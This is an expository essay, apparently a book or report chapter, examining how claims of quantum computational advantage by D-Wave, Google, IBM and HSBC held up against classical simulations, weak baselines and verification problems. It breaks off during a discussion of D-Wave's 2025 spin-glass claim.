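In 2015, Denchev, Boixo and colleagues at Google reported in *What is the Computational Value of Finite Range Tunneling?* that a newer machine, the D-Wave 2X, was about 100 million times faster than simulated annealing on a single processor core for problems with 945 variables. The exact figure at the largest size was 180 million.

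The team built a problem that would make simulated annealing fail, with tall, narrow energy barriers that simulated annealing must climb over but a quantum device can tunnel through. The comparison also used only a single core. Simulated annealing typically needed a billion independent attempts, so splitting them among a million cores would cut the ratio from 180 million to about 180.

Denchev and colleagues acknowledged that "one cannot claim a quantum speedup", because other classical algorithms solved most problems of this type much faster than the D-Wave machine. They expected those algorithms to become ineffective against the next generation of annealers.

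Mandrà, Zhu and colleagues (2016) compared the D-Wave machine with a wider range of classical methods in *Strengths and weaknesses of weak-strong cluster problems*. They divided these into sequential methods, which like simulated annealing gradually turn one setting up or down, generic methods that work on many problems, and methods tailored to this problem's structure. The machine beat every sequential method but lost to both of the other groups. Mandrà and colleagues considered the comparison with tailored methods slightly unfair, because the programmers had exploited knowledge of the problem. But Google had tailored the problem to the machine, matching the problem's clusters of variables to the cells of the D-Wave chip. Whether or not the tailored methods were a fair comparison, the machine still lost to the generic ones.

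A limited speedup can show that tunnelling helps this kind of machine, and the experiment gave good evidence that it does. The machine was "100 million times faster" than simulated annealing on one core, but a headline that omits the comparator implies that it was that much faster than classical computers in general.

### Sycamore's shrinking lead

Google's 2019 claim had a similar gap. It estimated that a classical computer would need 10,000 years for what Sycamore did in 200 seconds, which is about 1.6 billion times as long. As Aaronson explained, that estimate was for the Schrödinger–Feynman algorithm, which saves memory by doing far more computation. It was not a lower bound, because nobody has proved that every classical algorithm needs at least that long. Google had shown what Rønnow and colleagues call a potential speedup.

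IBM estimated that the simulation would take 2.5 days (216,000 seconds) using Summit's disks, which lowers the ratio to 1,080. IBM called this a conservative, worst-case estimate and said the simulation would also be far more accurate than the chip. Google stood by its estimate of 10,000 years, though several experts told Quanta Magazine (2019) that IBM was probably right.

Researchers using Alibaba's cloud then challenged the 10,000-year estimate without relying on Summit's disks. In *Classical Simulation of Quantum Supremacy Circuits* (2020), they split the calculation into nearly identical pieces, timed them on hardware comparable to Summit's, and estimated that the full calculation would take under 20 days. Because the hardware was comparable, nearly all of the reduction came from a better algorithm.

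*Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported a time of 304 seconds on Sunway, a new Chinese supercomputer, using about 42 million cores. That is only 1.5 times Sycamore's time, but later critics pointed out that the samples were correlated. Once a program has calculated the probability of one output string, it needs little extra computation to find the probabilities of strings that differ in a few places. Samples drawn from such a batch resemble one another, whereas Sycamore's are independent. *Redefining the Quantum Supremacy Baseline With a New Generation Sunway Supercomputer* allows a week, which is about 2,000 times as long as 304 seconds.

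Accuracy can distort the comparison just as badly. *Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits* (2021) used only 60 graphics processors (GPUs) and scored 0.739 on the cross-entropy test, about 370 times Sycamore's 0.002, but its samples were correlated too. Another group finished in 0.6 seconds by cutting the circuit into two independent halves, but scored less than a tenth of Sycamore's score.

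*Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits* (2021) reported the first classical simulation to produce independent samples at Sycamore's accuracy, which took about 15 hours on 512 GPUs. It estimated that a top supercomputer could ideally do this in a few dozen seconds. A review, *Quantum Advantage*, calls the 2021 result a weak refutation and says that experts widely regard a 2024 run as the first strong one. In that run, reported in *Leapfrogging Sycamore* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 1,432 GPUs produced three million independent samples in 86.4 seconds, about 14% of the 600 seconds Sycamore takes.

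| Classical side | Time | Ratio to Sycamore's time | Run or estimate | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | 10,000 years | 1.6 billion | Estimate | One low-memory algorithm |
| IBM, 2019 | 2.5 days | 1,080 | Estimate | Relies on Summit's disks |
| Alibaba, 2020 | Under 20 days | Under 8,640 | Estimate from timed pieces | No full-scale run |
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | 304 seconds | 1.5 | Run | Correlated samples |
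| First independent samples, 2021 | About 15 hours | 270 | Run | 512 GPUs |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 86.4 seconds for three million | 0.14 | Run | Same score, lower fidelity |

The quantum result is the same in every row. The ratio doesn't fall steadily, because the rows differ in hardware and in how strictly each team interpreted the task.

Even the last row has a loophole. Zhao and colleagues calculated 1,024 candidate strings for every sample and kept the most likely one, which raises the cross-entropy score without making the simulation more faithful. They measured its fidelity at about 0.02%, roughly a tenth of the chip's. Their run therefore beats Sycamore if the milestone is a cross-entropy score, but not if it is a minimum fidelity, which is the reading Hangleiter prefers. They also claimed to beat the chip on energy, but by their own figures the GPUs used 13.7 kilowatt-hours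 and cooling Sycamore took 4.3. *Achieving Energetic Superiority Through System-Level Quantum Circuit Simulation* (2024) compares energy as well as time for a second simulation that year, which ran on up to 2,304 GPUs.

Aaronson defended Google in 2019 by arguing that the ratio between quantum and classical performance at one problem size matters less than how it grows. He wrote that sceptics of D-Wave had wanted to see its lead increase as the hardware improved, and never saw a convincing case that it would. With Sycamore, both sides agreed that the difficulty of classical simulation came from the exponential number of amplitudes, so a few more qubits would restore the lead. He also compared operations instead of seconds. Even IBM's method needed 2 × 10²⁰ classical steps, against about 5 billion quantum gates, a ratio of 40 billion. This is a good reason to think that Google had found something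 real, but it doesn't support the 10,000-year estimate, which was the number that most people heard.

### The bond-trading trial

On 25 September 2025, HSBC (2025) announced that a trial with IBM had improved a prediction used in bond trading by "up to 34 percent" compared with "common classical techniques used in the industry". In its own announcement, IBM described the comparison as being with "purely classical techniques", a much larger class, although the underlying study had tested only four classical techniques.

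The task is to predict how likely a dealer's quote is to win when a customer asks several dealers to price a bond in a kind of blind auction. In *Enhanced fill probability estimates in institutional algorithmic bond trading*, Ciceri, Cottrell and colleagues (2025) fed data on 16,000 past requests, each described by 216 numbers, into a 109-qubit circuit on an IBM processor, which returned 327 new numbers for each request. They then trained four common machine-learning models on the original numbers and on the new ones.

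They scored each model by how often it ranks a randomly chosen winning quote above a randomly chosen losing one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The models averaged about 0.63 on the original data and 0.97 on data from the quantum computer. The "34%" is the difference between these two averages.

A noiseless simulation of the same circuit scored about 0.60, slightly worse than the original data. On the real machine, a shorter circuit scored 0.75 and a longer, noisier one 0.97. When the team swapped the operations that link pairs of qubits for idle periods of the same length, the results were comparable. The models' improvement therefore apparently did not come from the calculation the circuit was meant to perform.

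A leak might explain the gain. The machine's noise drifts over time, so its output might carry traces of when it processed each request, and those traces might be related to the outcomes. Ciceri and colleagues could not exclude this. When they reused the quantum-generated numbers for similar requests that the machine had never processed, the best score was still 0.89, which counts against the simplest kind of leak. But adding artificial noise to the simulation did not reproduce the gain, and the team could not explain it.

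In *HSBC unleashes yet another “qombie”*, Aaronson called the gain an artefact of the methods the team had chosen to compare. He also suspected selection bias, since teams seldom publish when a quantum method loses. He thought researchers should show a quantum advantage on some task, even a useless one, before looking for a commercial benefit from it. When a reader argued that useful noise is still useful, he replied that a systematic search would probably have found the same benefit in noise from non-quantum sources.

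The paper is more cautious than the publicity. It calls the size of the gain "questionable", says the gain might not carry over to other data, and claims only that quantum computers are becoming an additional tool for exploring financial models. HSBC's head of quantum technologies spoke of a "competitive edge" that would grow as the machines improved. *HSBC claims a quantum computing breakthrough in bond trading* (Nolan, 2025) reports that IBM's shares rose 5% that day and that the trial used historical data and no live trades. HSBC's release did not use the phrase "quantum advantage", and it named its comparator as "common techniques". A trader can learn from that comparison whether the method beats the usual ones, but an investor could easily take it as evidence about quantum computing.

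### How one weak baseline creates a win

In machine learning, a *baseline* is the simpler or standard method that a new one must beat. Pere (2025), in *Does Data Complexity Predict Quantum Advantage?*, measured how much the results depend on which baseline is chosen. The study compared simulated eight-qubit quantum models with classical ones in 8,100 combinations of data set, circuit and random starting point. Pere fixed the hypotheses, pass marks and main baseline in writing before the analysis. The main baseline was logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to make a prediction. Pere then repeated the comparison using each of five other standard models as the baseline.

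| Classical baseline | Quantum wins, all data | Quantum wins, parity data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 17.0% | 58.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Neural network | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Support-vector machine | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Random forest | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Gradient boosting | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Best of the six | 1.1% | 0.0% |

In a parity problem, the answer depends on whether the number of ones in the input is even or odd. No weighted sum can capture that, so logistic regression fails, while nearest neighbours does well by looking up similar examples. Pere's theory had predicted a quantum advantage on this data. A researcher who used logistic regression as the only baseline would have seen the quantum models win 58% of the time and taken that as confirmation. Writing the plan in advance did not protect against this mistake, because the plan named the weak baseline.

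Picking the best of six after seeing their scores slightly favours the classical side, because the top score is partly luck. But any one of the other five would have removed most of the apparent advantage. The study is weaker evidence about quantum models in general, since the ones it tested did no better than chance in 81.5% of the combinations. Pere left the six classical models untuned, and tuning could only have made them stronger.

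Tuning both sides equally isn't enough either if the classical opponent is weak. In *Quantum kernels on breast data*, researchers tried 60 configurations each of a quantum method and a support-vector machine for detecting lesions in simulated mammograms. The quantum method led by 0.17 on the scoring scale used in the HSBC trial, and a lead that large would arise by chance only about five times in a million. It led a random forest by only 0.002. The support-vector machine had already ranked fourth of five classical methods on the validation data, so the researchers could have spotted the weak opponent before the final test. In a separate experiment, reporting the best of 30 random starts instead of the average raised a score by 0.02, so a fair comparison also requires reporting how many attempts each side made.

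### A declared set that outsiders can extend

The machine should be compared against a declared set of methods that outsiders can add to. Before the test, the developer should list each algorithm with its hardware, required accuracy and tuning effort, and word the claim no more broadly than the list. The developer should also publish the problem and the results so that anyone can enter a method the developer missed. The claim fails if such a method beats the machine.

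A declared list is not enough, because developers design their tasks around the rivals they know. Google built the 2015 problem to defeat simulated annealing. Aaronson reported that for Sycamore it changed the type of two-qubit gate so that each gate would multiply the running time of certain simulation methods by four instead of two. He considered this entirely within the rules, and it is a sensible way to look for a hard task, but it makes the methods on the developer's own list the least likely to expose a weakness. IBM and Alibaba, which had not designed the task, found the faster methods within months.

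Outsiders could abuse an open set by writing a program that solves only the test problem. A reasonable limit is to allow them as much tailoring as the developer used. A critic may write a program for a specific problem if the developer picked that problem to suit its machine, but should use a general method if the developer claims to be faster on problems in general.

An open set also never closes, which suits science, but under a contract it would mean the developer could never collect its money. A contract can set a closing date for new entries and limit their hardware. Suppose a sponsor had offered Google a prize in October 2019, allowed a year for challenges, and accepted careful estimates as entries. IBM's estimate of 2.5 days would have been the best of those described here, and Google would have won a prize for being 100 times faster than any classical method. If the prize had instead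 been for a task that no classical computer can feasibly do, the sponsor would also have needed to say in advance whether 2.5 days on the world's largest supercomputer is feasible.

Sometimes a closed set is the right choice. The farmers' cooperative wants a robot to replace three workers who weed with hoes, so it makes sense to test the robot against those workers. A faster weeding machine on another continent matters only if the cooperative could buy it. HSBC could likewise defend a comparison with the models its traders would otherwise use. That comparison would support a claim about HSBC's options, but IBM's phrase "purely classical techniques" would still be too broad.

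## Verifying an answer that nobody can recompute

A quantum computer's lead over every classical rival means little if its output is wrong. Recomputing the output on a classical computer would check it, but would also show that a classical computer can do the task. If no classical computer can, nobody can say directly whether the quantum computer got the answer right.

The farmers' cooperative would have the same problem if a field were too large for its inspector to count. The inspector could count a few small plots and assume the robot does equally well elsewhere. Physicists have mostly done something similar since 2019.

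### Cross-entropy and its limits

Google's 2019 experiment and most later sampling experiments used the linear cross-entropy score. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, give the formula as

F = 2ⁿ × (average of p(x)) − 1

where n is the number of qubits, x is a string that the machine produced, and p(x) is the probability that a perfect machine would produce that string.

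Suppose a two-qubit circuit should produce its four strings with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. A machine that outputs noise produces each string a quarter of the time, so the average of p(x) is 0.25 and the score is 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 0. A perfect machine produces the likely strings more often, which raises the average to 0.365 and the score to 0.46. (For large random circuits, a perfect machine scores about 1.) But a broken machine that produces only the most likely string has an average of 0.5 and scores 1.0, more than twice the perfect machine's score.

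Anyone would notice a machine that kept repeating one string, but subtler versions of the trick are harder to spot. For example, Zhao and colleagues selected the most likely candidates in their simulation of Sycamore.

The formula also needs p(x), which someone has to calculate by classical simulation. Nobody can do this for the hardest circuits, so experimenters calculate the score for easier circuits and extrapolate. They may remove some gates so that the circuit splits into small patches, or use fewer layers. IBM calls the result a "proxy of a proxy" in *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, because the score stands in for fidelity and the easy circuit stands in for the hard one.

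The practice continues, including on IBM's own chips. In *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran random circuits on 61 qubits and estimated the fidelity in two ways. They used cross-entropy on circuits cut into three or four patches, and mirror benchmarking, in which the machine runs a circuit and then undoes it, which should return it to its starting state. The two estimates agreed at every depth where the team had both, which is good evidence that neither is badly off. But both methods rely on circuits that are easier to check than the target, and both depend on assumptions about the noise. Cross-entropy, for example, tracks fidelity only if errors are weak, evenly spread and independent over time.

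Another approach is to hide a secret in the circuit so that an examiner can recognise correct output. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first such scheme failed because a classical computer could extract the secret.

### IBM's circuit with built-in checks

In July 2026, researchers at IBM and the University of Chicago tried to certify the fidelity of a hard circuit without simulating it. They started from *Clifford gates*, a limited set of operations that classical computers can simulate efficiently even when the qubits are highly entangled. Adding enough *T gates*, which rotate a qubit by a fixed small angle, takes a circuit out of this easy class. The experiment worked as follows:

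1. Build a random Clifford circuit. The one in the July announcement had 70 qubits in a line, 70 layers and 2,415 two-qubit gates.
2. Attach check qubits, 27 in this case. Each one measures a pattern that has a known value if no error occurs. Discard every run in which a check gives the wrong value.
3. Measure the fidelity of the runs that remain. For a Clifford circuit, theory predicts the results of a long list of joint measurements with certainty. Pick some of these at random, count +1 for each correct result and −1 for each wrong one, and take the average. The number of measurements needed does not grow with the number of qubits.
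4. Insert T gates only at places where they leave the checks undisturbed. The team fitted in 468. IBM's hardware performs a T gate by changing the reference for later control pulses, which should add no noise.
5. Work out how much fidelity the T gates could have cost. Some errors happen to leave the Clifford circuit's output unchanged but could spoil the output once the T gates are in place. The fidelity of the hard circuit is therefore at least the fidelity from step 3 minus the share of kept runs with such an error.

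The team measured a fidelity of 0.32 for the Clifford circuit and certified, with 95% confidence, a fidelity of at least 0.284 for the hard one. Sycamore's estimated fidelity in 2019 was 0.002. The machine took 16.1 minutes to produce 2,051 usable samples from about 3.5 million runs, keeping about one run in 1,700, according to PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026).

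This improves on extrapolated cross-entropy because the fidelity bound allows for noise that is strong, uneven and correlated, and it applies to the hard circuit itself. It still depends on assumptions about the device. If each T gate came with a small error along its own axis of rotation, the checks would miss it and the true fidelity would be lower. Martiel and colleagues consider this physically unrealistic, and their bound held in tests with few enough T gates to allow other measurements. A test that used only the output would avoid such assumptions, but they acknowledge that no efficient one exists for random circuits.

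The case for hardness relied partly on the number of T gates. One family of simulators breaks the circuit into Clifford pieces, and researchers conjecture that t T gates require at least about 2^(0.228t) pieces, or roughly 10³² for 468 T gates. Martiel and colleagues also tried methods that exploit low entanglement and found them impractical too.

IBM (2026) announced the result on 30 July. Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, said that "we are now firmly in the quantum advantage era" and that the team had demonstrated a computation beyond the practical reach of classical computers.

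### How classical computers caught up

The computation was feasible by August. Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, used the fact that IBM had arranged the qubits in a line. They moved along the line from one end to the other, tracking all the times at once, whereas a simulator usually tracks all the qubits and steps forward in time. Neighbouring qubits share only about 35 gates over the 70 layers, and each gate adds one two-valued link, so the largest table had 2³⁵ entries instead of 2⁷⁰. The number and placement of the T gates did not affect the table's size.

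With 256 GPUs, the critics calculated the exact probabilities of all 2,051 published strings in 37.3 minutes. The strings' cross-entropy pointed to a fidelity of about 0.35, with a 95% range of 0.30 to 0.40, which is consistent with IBM's bound. The critics had therefore confirmed that the machine did what IBM said, and shown that a classical computer could check it. Hangleiter judges a claim by asking separately whether the experiment solved the task correctly, whether its advantage grows with size, and whether it beats the best classical attempt in practice. IBM's circuit met the first criterion, but whether it met the third was in doubt.

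It had not quite lost, because a sampler has to find its own strings, which usually takes several probability calculations for each one, rather than calculate the probability of strings it is given. Manabe and colleagues did not carry out a sampling run, but they estimated that one at IBM's certified fidelity would take 583 calculations and 10.6 minutes on the same processors. So few calculations are needed because a simulation with a fidelity of 0.284 has to get only 28.4% of its 2,051 samples right and can fill in the rest at random.

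IBM and its partners then replaced the circuit with one that has 64 qubits in a ring, 73 layers, 314 T gates and 12 check qubits. The ring blocks the shortcut because a simulator moving around it has to track two boundaries at once. The machine produced 1,389 samples in 14.5 minutes, with a certified fidelity of at least 0.349. Manabe and colleagues judged that their own methods could not handle the ring, and all three joined the revised paper as co-authors.

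In November Qiu and colleagues sampled the ring on eight GPUs. Their program sets 44 of the 64 output bits at random, calculates the amplitudes of all 2²⁰ ways to complete the string, and draws the remaining 20 bits with the correct probabilities. The first step works because the circuit scrambles the 44 bits so thoroughly that every combination is about equally likely. The run took 864 seconds, against 870 for the quantum computer. Qiu and colleagues call this a tie because their time leaves out some start-up steps, but doubling the number of GPUs would halve the time.

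They also certified their samples by recalculating 64 of the 1,389, chosen before the run, at higher precision. This gave a fidelity of at least 0.908. With only 64 checks, even a perfect sampler could not have certified a fidelity above 0.911. The classical and quantum figures are defined slightly differently, but both put an upper limit on how far the samples can be from ideal ones.

### Why the checks made the task easier

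Qiu and colleagues attribute the ring's weakness to the checks. A T gate leaves a check undisturbed only where the check would also miss an error along the same axis. Good checks miss few errors, so they leave few places for T gates.

Those places are mostly near the end of the circuit. The machine reads out the check qubits at the end, and each check covers more of the circuit the further back one traces it. A few layers before the end, the checks overlap so much that together they catch almost any error. In the ring, 278 of the 314 T gates are in the last ten layers and only one is in the first 50.

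A late T gate adds little classical work, because few gates remain to spread its effect to other qubits. The simulator's table grows with the number of independent T gates early in the circuit and with the entanglement around them. Qiu and colleagues tested this by moving 36 of the ring's T gates into the first half, ignoring the checks. The table became about 33,000 (2¹⁵) times larger. The total of 314 was therefore a very poor measure of how hard the circuit was to simulate.

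Martiel and colleagues had noticed that the T gates cluster at the end and called this a potential weakness. They tested smaller circuits and found that the restriction barely reduced how far the final state was from anything Clifford gates could produce. The test was sensible, but it measured only the final state, so it could not reveal a simulation method that depends on when the T gates occur.

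An earlier IBM circuit shows the same conflict more starkly. It had 70 qubits and no T gates, and only an unusual final measurement made it hard to simulate. Its designers had estimated that a classical computer would need up to 10²⁵ seconds. Qiu and colleagues sampled it exactly in 1,265 seconds, less than the 1,950 seconds the quantum computer took. The qubits were so strongly entangled that half of the output bits were fair coin flips, which a program can generate without using the circuit.

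None of this proves that a checkable circuit must be easy. Qiu and colleagues built circuits with many permitted T gates and no loss of certified fidelity, and they describe the conflict as one that arises in sufficiently deep circuits with good checks.

Within a week of Qiu and colleagues' submission, IBM replied with a revised ring that has 35 T gates in the first half, which puts it far beyond their method. But the revision weakened the certificate. The new circuit has fewer checks, and its certified fidelity is less than half that of the first ring.

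| Circuit | Check qubits | Certified fidelity | Best classical answer described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-qubit line | 27 | 0.284 | Probabilities of all published strings in 37.3 minutes on 256 GPUs |
| 64-qubit ring | 12 | 0.349 | Samples with a fidelity of at least 0.908 in 14.4 minutes on 8 GPUs |
| Revised 64-qubit ring | 7 | 0.162 | None |

### Whether replacing the circuit was honest

Replacing the line with the ring was honest as a scientific revision. IBM did not change its definition of advantage, and each new circuit was meant to be harder for classical computers. A note in the revised paper describes the simulation of the line and explains why the ring replaced it. Martiel and colleagues also wrote that they expected simulation times to change, and that their main aim was to show that a circuit can be hard to simulate and still have a trustworthy fidelity. The simulation of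 the line did not entirely undermine that aim, because it supported the fidelity bound.

The headline is harder to defend. Gambetta's statement referred to a particular computation, and IBM does not appear to have withdrawn it after the claims for the line and then the ring failed. On the day of the announcement, IBM's blog said that announcing an advantage "does not close the case", and the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public site that IBM helped to launch, listed the results as candidates. Readers of the blog therefore had fair warning, but the press release announced that an era had begun.

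If IBM can move its headline claim to a new circuit whenever someone simulates the old one classically, no simulation can ever refute the claim. Suppose a sponsor offers a prize for a computation that classical computers cannot simulate for a year. Three circuits that last four months each should not win it. The developer may enter a replacement, but the year has to start again, and the sponsor should mark the old claim as refuted. IBM could have treated its announcement the same way by adding a dated correction that names the circuit the claim now rests on.

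### The other two July claims

IBM announced two more demonstrations of quantum advantage on 30 July, one with the software company Qedma and one with Algorithmiq. Both estimate a physical quantity instead of producing samples, and neither has a certificate like the one for the line.

*Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation* (2026) reports that Qedma's team simulated a magnetic material under repeated pulses. On 51 qubits, the results agreed with classical calculations for about 11 pulses, up to the point where those calculations became unreliable. A method of correcting for noise without introducing systematic error remained practical up to pulse 16. After that, the team used a less demanding extrapolation, which could be biased. The team repeated the measurement at selected points on Quantinuum's machines, which have a different kind of noise,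 and got matching results. This is good evidence that the effect does not come from one machine's faults, although it doesn't cover the whole 74-qubit experiment.

Algorithmiq's team used 56 qubits to measure an *operator Loschmidt echo*, which tracks how information spreads through a disordered material. *Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification* (2026) compares the result with several classical methods. According to PostQuantum, the classical methods disagreed with the quantum result and with one another, while the quantum estimates agreed to within 0.03 across five noise settings. This agreement rules out errors that vary with the noise. But the team applied the same correction in all five settings, so a bias in that correction could shift every estimate in the same direction.

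Results for a related 70-qubit circuit show how little anyone can conclude from such disagreements. As of May 2026, Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers* listed a value of 0.673 from IBM's hardware. A program on a laptop gave 0.614 in about half an hour, and another classical method gave 0.87 or 0.95, depending on how its users rescaled the result. The laptop and the quantum computer may both be nearly right, but none of the entries has the provable error bars that the site's maintainers ask for.

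As of early December 2026, no published simulation appears to have reproduced either July result. Hangleiter, quoted by PostQuantum, said that both papers in effect report that the results seem hard to simulate, and thought that appropriate. IBM made a stronger claim in its headline, that IBM and Qedma "demonstrate quantum advantage".

### Google's Quantum Echoes

In October 2025 Google announced Quantum Echoes, an experiment on its Willow chip. The chip runs a random circuit, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures how far the disturbance has spread. The harder version goes through this cycle twice. The result is a single number for each circuit, so a second quantum computer could in principle check it by repeating the measurement. Samples from a random circuit can't be compared as simply, because two perfect machines would produce different strings.

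The 65-qubit measurement took 2.1 hours per circuit. *Quantum Advantage* reports Google's estimate that the supercomputer Frontier would need 3.2 years, about 13,000 times as long.

Hagar (2026), in *The NISQ Trap*, accepts that nobody has reproduced the experiment, but raises several objections. Google checked its values against exact answers only up to 40 qubits. It multiplied the raw signal by about 20 to correct for noise, and its score ignores the average and the spread of the values, so an error in either would not show. A classical method that leaves out some gates would take only minutes to hours per circuit. Google rejected that method because nobody can determine its error at 65 qubits without an exact simulation or an extrapolation. Google's reason is reasonable, but it also relies on an extrapolation for its own accuracy at 65 qubits.

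Researchers have since tested the claim in several ways. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) ruled out one leading classical method that Google had not tried. In October, *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) counted the 65-qubit experiment as an advantage already achieved. Two papers in November described efficient classical algorithms for qubits in a line. Liu, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics*, handled both versions of the measurement, and *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC⁽¹⁾ in 1D* (2026) gave a proof for the simpler one. These results show that the difficulty of simulation can depend heavily on how the qubits are arranged. Google's chip is a two-dimensional grid, which Liu, who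 works at IBM, and his colleagues say remains an open problem, so the claim still stood in early December.

### Hagar against Aaronson

Hagar published his paper two weeks before IBM's announcement. His strongest argument explains why classical computers keep catching up with noisy intermediate-scale quantum (NISQ) machines, which lack full error correction. He argues that noise limits these machines to circuits that are effectively short or have a strong mathematical structure, and that classical algorithms exploit those properties. If he is right, the next demonstration on a NISQ machine will probably fail too, and only error correction will change that.

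Aaronson's strongest reply is that noise has not yet destroyed the quantum advantage. Physicists have known since the 1990s that a machine needs error correction to keep that advantage as circuits grow, but Google and Quantinuum have run random circuits on about 100 qubits without losing the signal. Quantinuum's gates were accurate enough that its cross-entropy score did not shrink to a tiny fraction, as Sycamore's had. No current classical method comes close to simulating these circuits. Aaronson adds that future error-corrected machines would get their advantage from the same source, the exponential number of amplitudes.

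Aaronson and Hagar disagreed in the comments about a 2025 theorem that Hagar says settles the dispute over Google's random circuit sampling. Aaronson objected that the algorithm takes exponentially longer as circuits get deeper. Hagar pointed out that this objection applies to an intermediate result, and that the main theorem avoids the problem if correlations in the noisy output fade quickly enough. He also conceded that the theorem describes very large circuits and that nobody has reproduced Google's samples.

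That concession weakens his tally, in which a demonstration can count as defeated even though nobody has reproduced it. His opening example is a trapped-ion experiment for which the classical algorithm handles only the easier part, and he accepts that the experiment's central claim still stands. A developer who claimed a victory for an algorithm nobody had run would attract criticism, and a sceptic should meet the same standard. Aaronson has the better case on unstructured random circuits.

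Hagar's argument about verification is stronger. He argues that Aaronson's evidence is circular, because the cross-entropy signal that is supposed to show that classical computers can't match these experiments is an extrapolation. Aaronson had already written that checking the samples seems as hard as faking them, and called this the experiments' central drawback. Aaronson trusts the extrapolation because well-tested physics predicts the result, whereas Hagar wants someone to measure how the noise behaves at scale.

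Classical computers again exploited structure to reproduce IBM's line and ring results, which partly supports Hagar. But IBM had discarded most of the faulty runs, and the structure in the ring came from the checks rather than from the limits of noisy hardware. His theory doesn't predict that. He can still fairly object that no demonstration of quantum advantage has yet used any of the protocols cryptographers have designed to let a classical computer check a quantum computation without simulating it.

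## How much a critic must reproduce

Hagar and D-Wave disagree about the *burden of refutation*, which is what a critic must show before a claim counts as defeated and its maker ought to withdraw it. Hagar counts some quantum demonstrations as defeated although nobody has reproduced them, while D-Wave treats its best-known result as undefeated until somebody has reproduced all of it.

How much a critic must reproduce depends on how much the claim covers. Suppose a robot maker says that no crew could weed a particular onion field as fast as its robot did. One crew that matches the robot's time on that field refutes the claim. If the company says its robot is faster on every onion field, a crew only has to win on one. But if it says the robot is usually faster, a crew has to win on a fair sample of onion fields.

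Now suppose the company tests the robot on onions, carrots, beets and lettuce, in wet soil and dry, and announces that it "outperforms human weeders". If a crew then wins on carrots in dry soil, the company can say that the claim still holds and the crew can say that it is false, because nobody specified how the claim depends on the individual results.

### D-Wave's claim

In March 2025 *Science* published D-Wave's claim to have done a simulation that classical computers could not. A preprint of the work, *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation* (King, Nocera and colleagues, 2024), had appeared a year earlier. The claim was about simulating how a quantum system changes over time, whereas D-Wave's earlier speed claims were about finding the lowest-energy arrangement of linked switches.

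The system is a *spin glass*, a set of tiny magnets (spins) that each point up or down. Each link between two spins is set at random to favor either matching or opposite directions, so no arrangement satisfies every link. The annealer starts with each spin in an equal blend of up and down, then strengthens the links while weakening the field that maintains the blend. This takes billionths of a second, too little time for the spins to settle into their best arrangement. The task is to sample the arrangements they end up in.

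King's team varied five things:

- *Lattice*: square, cubic, diamond or *biclique*. In a biclique the spins form two groups, and every spin in one group has a link to every spin in the other. On the cubic and biclique lattices, a tightly linked pair of spins (a dimer) occupies each site.
- *Link strengths*: either spread evenly between −1 and 1, or always exactly −1 or 1. Correlations spread faster in the second case, which makes it harder to simulate.
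- *Size*: up to 567 spins.
- *Annealing time*: 7 to 40 nanoseconds.
- *Measurement*: how strongly pairs of spins agree, a statistic that needs groups of four spins, and the full samples.

On small systems, the team compared the annealer with nearly exact classical calculations and found close agreement. Nobody could calculate the answers for the largest systems, so the team checked whether the measurements changed with size and annealing time at the rate theory predicts, and they did on all four lattices. This is good evidence, but the check uses averages over hundreds of random cases, so it could miss errors in individual ones.

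The best-known estimate in the claim is that the supercomputer Frontier would need "nearly a million years" to match the annealer on the largest problems. That estimate covers one classical method, *matrix product states*, which arranges all the spins along a single chain and compresses the entanglement between the two sides of each cut. In three dimensions every cut severs many links, and the computation grows exponentially with their number. The team extrapolated the estimate from small systems, and its preprint had said "millions of years". *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics* (Mauron and Carleo, 2025) estimates 10³⁵ years for the same method on the largest diamond lattice. Because these estimates vary so much, they show only that the method would take far too long.

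King's team also tried two other kinds of classical method, but they did so badly on modest-sized square lattices that the team could not extrapolate from the results. Rønnow and colleagues would call the million-year figure a potential speedup, because it compares the annealer with one chosen algorithm. The preprint went further, concluding that "no known approach" could match the annealer's accuracy in a reasonable time.

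### What the first critics matched

The first challenges came in the same month as the *Science* paper. One was from Tindall's group at the Flatiron Institute, which had already simulated IBM's utility experiment. *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (Tindall, Mello and colleagues, 2025) represents each spin or dimer with its own small table of numbers, connected in the same pattern as the lattice.

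To keep the tables small, the program has to estimate how the rest of the network affects each one. An exact calculation would take too long, so Tindall's group used *belief propagation*, an algorithm from the 1980s. Each table repeatedly receives a short summary from each of its neighbours, and the program treats these summaries as independent, as they would be in a network without loops. In a real lattice, influence can travel round a loop and arrive from two directions, so the group used more careful methods for the final measurements, including one that adds corrections for short loops.

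Where nearly exact answers existed, the classical simulation had a lower error in two-spin correlations than the annealer on the square and diamond lattices, and about the same error on the cubic lattice. Physics World's *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* reports the same pattern. The simulation's computing time grew only in proportion to the number of spins. The version that *Science* published in May 2026 included diamond lattices of up to 900 spins, more than D-Wave had used. Tindall and colleagues did not try the biclique, links of exactly ±1, or four-spin measurements.

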